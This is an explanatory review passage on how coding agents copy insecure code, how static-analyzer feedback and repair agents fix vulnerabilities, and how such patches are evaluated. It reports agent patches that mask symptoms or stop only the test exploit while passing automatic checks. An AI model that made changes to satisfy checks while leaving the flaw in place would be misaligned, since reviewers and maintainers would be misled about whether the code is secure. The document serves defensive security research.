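Pearce and colleagues found that Copilot tended to imitate the SQL queries already in a file, whether they were safe or unsafe. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) shows that much stronger agents still do this.

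Sun and colleagues prepared 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. The agent had to write the same missing code in both tasks of a pair, but similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one and insecure in the other. They then ran each solution on an input known to trigger the flaw. Across five agents, the share of solutions that compiled and handled this input safely was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

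The effect was smaller when agents wrote a new web backend beside applications it did not depend on. Compared with an otherwise empty project, insecure applications lowered the secure-and-correct rate by an average of 3.4 points and secure applications raised it by 4.4. Agents probably rely more on existing code when their own code has to fit into it.

A general security reminder reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In the C and C++ projects, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 100% where the similar code was secure, but only to 68% where it was insecure. Telling agents to follow the project's style made them copy more vulnerabilities. A warning against copying bugs helped in the C and C++ projects, but in the backend tasks, agents given this warning benefited less from similar secure code than agents given the style instruction.

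Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review the vulnerable C and C++ solutions the agents had written. They identified the flaw about 70% of the time, but no agent had warned of it in more than 12% of its original answers. A separate review could therefore catch many of these flaws, and fixing the existing code before an agent starts work could also prevent many of them.

### Feedback from a static analyzer

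A static analyzer can tell the model which line to change. Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, give an example in which GPT-4o writes a function that counts the rows of a database table. The loop works like this:

1. **Generate.** The model inserts the table's name, which the caller supplies, directly into the query:

   ```python
   query = f"SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {table_name}"
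   cursor.execute(query)
   ```

2. **Scan.** Bandit reports a "possible SQL injection vector through string-based query construction".
3. **Return the finding.** The software places this message beside the line in question and asks for a corrected program.
4. **Revise.** The model uses a placeholder:

   ```python
   cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
   ```

5. **Rescan.** Bandit checks the new program, which no longer builds its query from strings.
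6. **Stop.** The loop ends when no findings remain or after a fixed number of rounds, here ten.

The revision prevents the injection, but the database rejects the query because a placeholder can stand for a value such as an email address, not for a table name. One working fix is to check the name against a list of permitted tables, then build the query as before. Bandit would probably still flag that version because it contains the same string pattern. A loop that relied on Bandit alone would therefore accept the broken program and keep revising the working one.

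Blyth and colleagues guard against this by running functional tests and rejecting any revision that makes a passing program fail. On 470 Python tasks, their loop reduced the share of GPT-4o's programs with Bandit findings from 45% to 13% in the best configuration. The share that passed the tests rose from 37% to 47%, but analyzer feedback alone may not account for that gain, because the loop also gave the model details of failed tests.

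Yan and colleagues compared plain CodeQL findings with versions that GPT-4o had expanded into an explanation and instructions for a fix. Plain findings made every model's code more secure. The expanded versions improved security further on two of three benchmarks, mainly for models that were good at following instructions. They did not consistently help on the third, whose realistic tasks often involve several weaknesses at once.

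Both studies scored security with the same analyzer that had guided the revisions, which overstates the gain. The loop changes a program until the analyzer reports nothing, so a rewrite counts as a fix even if it only hides the flagged pattern or removes a false alarm. Bruni and colleagues and Andročec used scanners that had not guided the revisions, which avoids this bias, but those scanners can still miss vulnerabilities. Wu, Zhao, Sun and their colleagues used tests or attacks instead.

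### Inserting findings during generation

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this bias while testing two kinds of analyzer feedback that need less computation. Both run Semgrep after each new line if the unfinished program is valid Python, and intervene at the first alert.

In the Comment method, the model writes a short comment before each block of code describing it. When Semgrep flags a line, the software deletes everything back to the last such comment before that line. It then adds a comment containing Semgrep's message and a promise to avoid the issue, and the model continues from there.

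Steering deletes the flagged line and everything after it, then adds the alert and advice on fixing it to the prompt. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore advice that conflicts with the task. If the same alert comes back, the model starts over. It can go back at most five times.

These methods used just 0.9 to 1.9 times as many output tokens as ordinary generation, because the model usually rewrites only part of the program. PromSec, the loop that used the most tokens, used up to 24.1 times as many. Scanning every line also takes time, and with a fast model Steering took 3.4 to 9.6 times as long as ordinary generation.

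Lunghi and colleagues tested three models on three Python benchmarks, judging security by tests, by live attacks or, for the RiskyPy benchmark, by a separate language model. RiskyPy suits analyzer feedback especially well, since its creators chose its 73 tasks partly because analyzers flagged a model's solutions. These are the results there for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models. FDSP is a loop in which the model proposes several fixes for Bandit's findings, and Self-Refine is self-criticism without an analyzer:

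| Method | Working | Working and secure (judge) | Working with no analyzer alerts | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 96.3% | 52.5% | 10.0% | 1× |
| Comment | 81.3% | 45.7% | 22.4% | 1.9× |
| Steering | 82.2% | 64.4% | 57.1% | 1.7× |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 66.2% | 53.9% | 9.8× |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 63.5% | 26.5% | 18.3× |

Steering improved the secure-and-correct rate by about 12 points according to the judge and about 47 points according to the analyzers. Self-Refine did nearly as well as Steering without an analyzer, but it cost much more. Comment made the result worse according to the judge, although the analyzers showed an improvement.

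Lunghi and colleagues compared analyzer feedback with no feedback on RiskyPy, using Comment, Steering and two versions of FDSP on each of the three models. The gain was significant in all 12 comparisons when measured by the analyzers, but in only 2 when measured by the judge. One reason is that the judge rated 39% to 52% of the working programs with alerts as already safe. The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with each of two human experts on about 73% of a sample of 50 programs, although the experts agreed with each other on only 66%.

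Feedback did the most obvious harm when an alert contradicted the task. BaxBench requires a server to accept connections from outside its container, but Semgrep has a rule against the setting that allows this. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases where the original server had worked, even though they had been told to put the task first. Steering therefore lowered DeepSeek's secure-and-correct rate on BaxBench from 38.9% to 28.6%. Fewer attacks succeeded, partly because they could no longer reach the servers.

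Other failures came from fixes that required the model to restructure the program. Replacing Python's standard XML parser with a safer one is simple, and for two of the three models Steering secured more of these programs than it broke. Removing `eval` from a calculator is harder because the program needs another way to calculate the result. For alerts about `eval`, DeepSeek produced a secure, working program in 21 of 33 cases and broke none. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, did so in 2 of 63 cases and broke 23 programs that had worked. No kind of feedback significantly improved the secure-and-correct rate of either Qwen model on any benchmark.

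On SecEvalPlus, the third benchmark, the analyzers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but failed a security test, so a model that fixed every alert perfectly would still have left more than 94% of those programs insecure.

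## Repairing vulnerabilities: the zero-shot study and its successors

With analyzer feedback, a model revises code it has just written, whereas repair usually involves older code that people depend on. A patch therefore has to remove the flaw without breaking anything else. In 2021, language models could do this in small programs but were unreliable in real-world software, even when researchers told them where the flaw was. Agents can now find and patch vulnerabilities in large projects on their own. But many patches that pass every automatic test are still wrong, so companies that offer repair agents have people review them.

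### The zero-shot study

*Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models* (Pearce, Tan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models could repair vulnerabilities "zero-shot", meaning without training on security fixes. The study, by much the same group as the Copilot study, appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023. It covered three of OpenAI's Codex models, two models from AI21, the open model PolyCoder, and a small model that the group had trained.

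In the first experiments, CodeQL scanned a program and reported the flaw. The group's software replaced the vulnerable code with a comment based on the report. The model continued from that comment, and the software inserted the result into the original program. Functional tests then checked whether the program worked, and CodeQL checked whether the flaw was gone.

Pearce and colleagues started with 117 working but vulnerable programs that Codex had written. Two Codex models produced 58,500 patches, 500 for each program, and 3,688 of them (6.3%) made the program both secure and correct. Among patches that compiled, 29.6% of those for SQL injection succeeded, but only 2.2% of those for a C program that reserved too little memory for a piece of text. In one example, the program reserved 16 bytes, and the repair prompt included CodeQL's warning that the text could need 318.

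Writing the programs again from scratch would probably have worked better than repairing them. When Codex first wrote them, 93.6% of its attempts at the SQL task and 4.4% of its attempts at the C task were both secure and correct. The repair prompts included the vulnerable code as a comment, which may have led the models to copy it.

The next experiment tested this by comparing five prompt templates on seven short, hand-written programs, each with a different weakness. Two of the templates kept the old code but "commented it out", so that the model could read it but the computer would ignore it. Each template produced 2,000 patches:

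| In place of the vulnerable code | Compile | Work | Work and are secure | Success among those that compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,316 | 646 | 530 | 40.2% |
| "bugfix: fixed [name of flaw]" | 1,213 | 539 | 445 | 36.7% |
| "fixed [name of flaw] bug" | 1,204 | 592 | 466 | 38.7% |
| Name of flaw and commented-out code | 1,345 | 1,140 | 665 | 49.4% |
| The same, with CodeQL's error message | 1,315 | 1,104 | 690 | 52.5% |

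In total, 2,796 of the 10,000 patches succeeded, and every program got at least one successful patch.

The old code helped mainly by showing what the program was supposed to do. One program had to put its greeting to a visitor inside HTML paragraph tags, but only the vulnerable line contained those tags. Without that line, the models almost never produced a page that passed the functional tests.

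But the old code also led models to repeat the flaw. The number of patches that worked but were still vulnerable rose from 116 with no help to 414 with the fullest template. The fullest template still gave the most successful patches, but 63% of its working patches were secure, compared with 82% with no help. For a program that redirected visitors to other web pages, the strongest Codex model succeeded in 43 of 50 attempts with no help and 4 of 50 with the old code and error message.

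### Twelve real vulnerabilities

Pearce and colleagues then tested the models on 12 CVEs in three open-source C projects that process images or XML files. Some of the files had more than 15,000 lines, but the models could handle only 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, including their answer. The researchers' software therefore gave the models the constants defined in the file and the vulnerable function up to the flaw, and cut lines from the top if the prompt was still too long. It took the flaw's location from the developers' fix, so the models didn't have to find it.

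To test the patches, the researchers used sanitizers, which add checks to a program when it is compiled. AddressSanitizer, for example, checks each memory access as the program runs and reports any outside the permitted area. A sanitizer can detect a flaw only when an input triggers it, so each vulnerability also needed a proof-of-concept input. A patch passed if this input no longer caused an error and the project's own tests still succeeded.

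One of the vulnerabilities was in Libtiff, a library for TIFF images. A loop reads the parts of an image into an array called `srcbuffs`, which has room for `MAX_SAMPLES` entries. The loop runs `spp` times, but nothing stops `spp` from being larger than `MAX_SAMPLES`, so a malicious image can make the program write past the end of the array.

The prompt ended with a comment naming the flaw ("stack buffer overflow"), the commented-out loop, the word "FIXED" and the loop's first word, `for`. A Codex model continued with a second condition:

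```c
for (s = 0; s < spp; s++)                          // before
for (s = 0; (s < spp) && (s < MAX_SAMPLES); s++)   // after
```

The model then repeated the next lines of the original file. The software used this overlap to find where the patch ended, and inserted only the new loop header. The patch does the same thing as the developers' fix, but the model may have reproduced that fix from its training data. The researchers could search only the training data of their own small model, and they found the Libtiff fix there.

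Overall, 982 of 19,600 patches passed, and 8 of the 12 vulnerabilities got at least one passing patch. ExtractFix, an earlier repair tool that does not use a language model, had repaired 10 of them. The models did best when the fix was short and local. Three of the four vulnerabilities they never fixed needed substantial new code, and the fourth needed a small but subtle change to nested loops.

Among patches that compiled, those written from short comments now had the highest success rate, at up to 23.9%, compared with 11% to 15% for templates that included the old code. But fewer of the short-comment patches compiled. Across the templates, about 4% to 6% of all patches succeeded, so the choice of template made little difference.

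Even the 8 repairs overstate the result. For each model and vulnerability, Pearce and colleagues examined the passing patch with the highest model confidence. They judged 24 of these 38 patches unreasonable, including every one for two of the 8 "repaired" vulnerabilities. The tests had missed bugs that the patches introduced or left behind. This is an old problem in program repair. Pearce and colleagues cite a study in which only 2 of the 55 fixes claimed for an earlier tool, GenProg, passed stricter testing.

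### What repeated attempts can achieve

About 5% of the attempts on real vulnerabilities passed the tests. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

so a model that usually fails could still be useful. But attempts on the same vulnerability are not independent, because the model sees the same code and tends to make the same mistakes. Each vulnerability got about 1,600 attempts, and four never got a passing patch. With independent 5% chances, this would be practically impossible for even one of them.

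The 5% is an average over vulnerabilities that the models could often fix and others that they couldn't fix at all. If the chance of a fix per attempt were 10% for half of the vulnerabilities and zero for the rest, the average would still be 5%, but 50 attempts at each vulnerability would fix only about half of them.

Sampling also requires a way to recognise a good patch. Tests can discard most of the bad ones, but a person may still have to choose among several that pass. Most of the passing patches that Pearce and colleagues examined were bad.

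### Finding the flaw and stopping the exploit

In *VulnRepairEval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) required models to find the flaw themselves. They gave 12 models the complete vulnerable files for 23 CVEs in Python projects and asked for a patch in the standard format. They then ran a working exploit against the original program and the patched one in separate, otherwise identical containers. A patch counted as successful if the exploit worked on the original but failed on the patched version.

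The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed 5 of the 23 (21.7%). DeepSeek R1 fixed 4, and GPT-4o fixed none. These results are not directly comparable with the 8 of 12 in the zero-shot study, which gave the models each vulnerability's location and many more attempts.

Finding the flaw was the main difficulty. The six reasoning models that Wang and colleagues examined more closely missed it in 57% to 78% of cases. Naming the type of vulnerability in the prompt didn't consistently help. Running the models in the coding agent SWE-agent raised DeepSeek V3's successes from 3 to 6 but reduced DeepSeek R1's from 4 to 1.

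Exploits are realistic tests of security, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether the patched programs still worked, so a patch that disabled the vulnerable feature would count as a success. A patch that blocked only the exploit used in the test would also count. DeepSeek V3 often added filters for suspicious input, which stopped the exploits but did not always remove the underlying flaw.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

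The AI Cyber Challenge tested systems that had to find vulnerabilities and patch them without human help. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours on real open-source C and Java projects in which the organisers had planted vulnerabilities. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models.

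DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43, taking 45 minutes per patch on average. According to Zhang and colleagues, the systems also found 25 real vulnerabilities, which nobody had planted, and patched 12 of them.

These systems overcame two major limits of the zero-shot study. They found the flaws themselves by combining language models with fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs until something crashes. They also searched whole projects, the largest with 4.9 million lines, for the code they needed. But in two thirds of the scored challenges, they only had to examine a recent change to the project.

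The systems checked each patch by rebuilding the project and rerunning the proof-of-concept input, and all but one also ran the project's own tests. If a check failed, the system could use the result to try again. The organisers tested submitted patches against inputs from all the teams, so a patch that blocked only one input was more likely to fail. They also reviewed patches by hand after the final, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on a related repair system.

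Zhang and colleagues measured how much such a review matters. They gave two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and a simpler one called MultiRetrieval, a proof-of-concept input and crash report for each planted vulnerability. Claude Code's patches passed all automatic checks for 53 of the 63 vulnerabilities, and MultiRetrieval's for 57. Experts judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%) to be wrong.

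Some of these patches hid the symptom, for example by adding a fixed limit to an endless loop without correcting what made the loop endless. Others changed the program's behaviour in ways the tests didn't cover. One patch to an archive tool rewrote the links inside archives when it only needed to check their safety. Another left an image with the wrong colours along its edges.

The two highest-scoring teams did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. The more accurate systems tested patches against several inputs, fuzzed the patched program or had a language model criticise the patch. These checks probably helped, but the systems differed in too many other ways to tell how much each check contributed.

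### Checking the diagnosis as well as the patch

A patch often fails because the agent has misunderstood the flaw. *EviRepair* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore has agents check the diagnosis before any agent writes a patch. Given a vulnerability report, three agents work separately. One traces how an attacker's input could reach the vulnerable code, another writes a program that triggers the flaw, and a third works out which inputs the patch must block and which it must still accept.

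A reviewing agent reruns some of the earlier agents' tests and sends unsupported findings back for more work. It cannot treat agreement between those agents as evidence. Once it approves the diagnosis, another agent writes a patch and tests it on inputs it should block, inputs it should accept and variants of the attack. A final reviewer sees the diagnosis, patch and test results, but not the reasoning of the agent that wrote the patch.

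Shi and colleagues compared EviRepair with two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex (a newer product than the 2021 models of that name) and the open-source OpenCode. They ran each with the same three language models. PatchEval has 230 CVEs in Go, Python and JavaScript and gives agents only a description of the flaw and the project. SEC-bench has 300 tasks and also provides sanitizer output. These are the shares of tasks in which the patch passed hidden tests:

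| Benchmark and model | Codex | OpenCode | EviRepair |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchEval, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 78.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| PatchEval, GLM-5.2 | 67.4% | 60.9% | 73.0% |
| PatchEval, Qwen3.8-27B | 64.4% | 67.0% | 75.2% |
| SEC-bench, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 73.0% | 90.0% | 96.3% |
| SEC-bench, GLM-5.2 | 62.0% | 77.3% | 94.0% |
| SEC-bench, Qwen3.8-27B | 52.7% | 82.7% | 89.0% |

EviRepair was best in every row, but with DeepSeek on PatchEval it solved only three more tasks than OpenCode. Much of the progress since VulnRepairEval therefore seems to come from better models and general coding agents, although the benchmarks are too different to compare directly.

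EviRepair helped most when the fix was far from where the program crashed, or when the agent had to decide which requests to allow. It had no advantage on flaws that make a server send requests to other addresses, probably because the test environment had no network access and the agents could not reproduce the attack. It solved none of the few tasks that required changes to four or more files.

When Shi and colleagues replaced the teams of agents with a single agent, GLM-5.2's score on PatchEval fell from 73.0% to 60.9%. This suggests that dividing and reviewing the work helps, but doing so also takes more model calls and costs more. Human experts did not review the patches, so some that passed may be wrong, as in the AI Cyber Challenge.

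### Repair agents in use

Google DeepMind's CodeMender uses a debugger, static analysis and fuzzing to find the cause of a flaw. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes a case in which a crash report pointed to a memory overflow, but the mistake was in how the program tracked XML elements. After CodeMender writes a patch, a language model compares the old and new code for unintended changes. In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, and human researchers reviewed every patch before submission. Popa and Flynn don't report how many patches the reviewers rejected, so the 72 fixes don't show how reliable CodeMender is on its own.

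In July 2026, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service that fuzzes open-source projects. Each patch must compile, stop the crash and pass functional tests, according to Kilian and Ingram's *From Finding to Fixing* (2026). Google engineers also review the patches during the trial period, partly because project maintainers already receive many AI-generated patches that take more time to check than they save. The service covers only memory-safety flaws in C and C++, where fuzzing supplies an input that reproduces the crash.

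OpenAI released a similar agent, Codex Security, in March 2026. It tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment and creates proof-of-concept exploits, according to Axios' *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews* (2026). OpenAI's *Codex Security* help page describes its patches as proposals for the user's team to review.

Fixing vulnerabilities now takes longer than finding them. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 680 open-source projects, but knew of patches for only 629.
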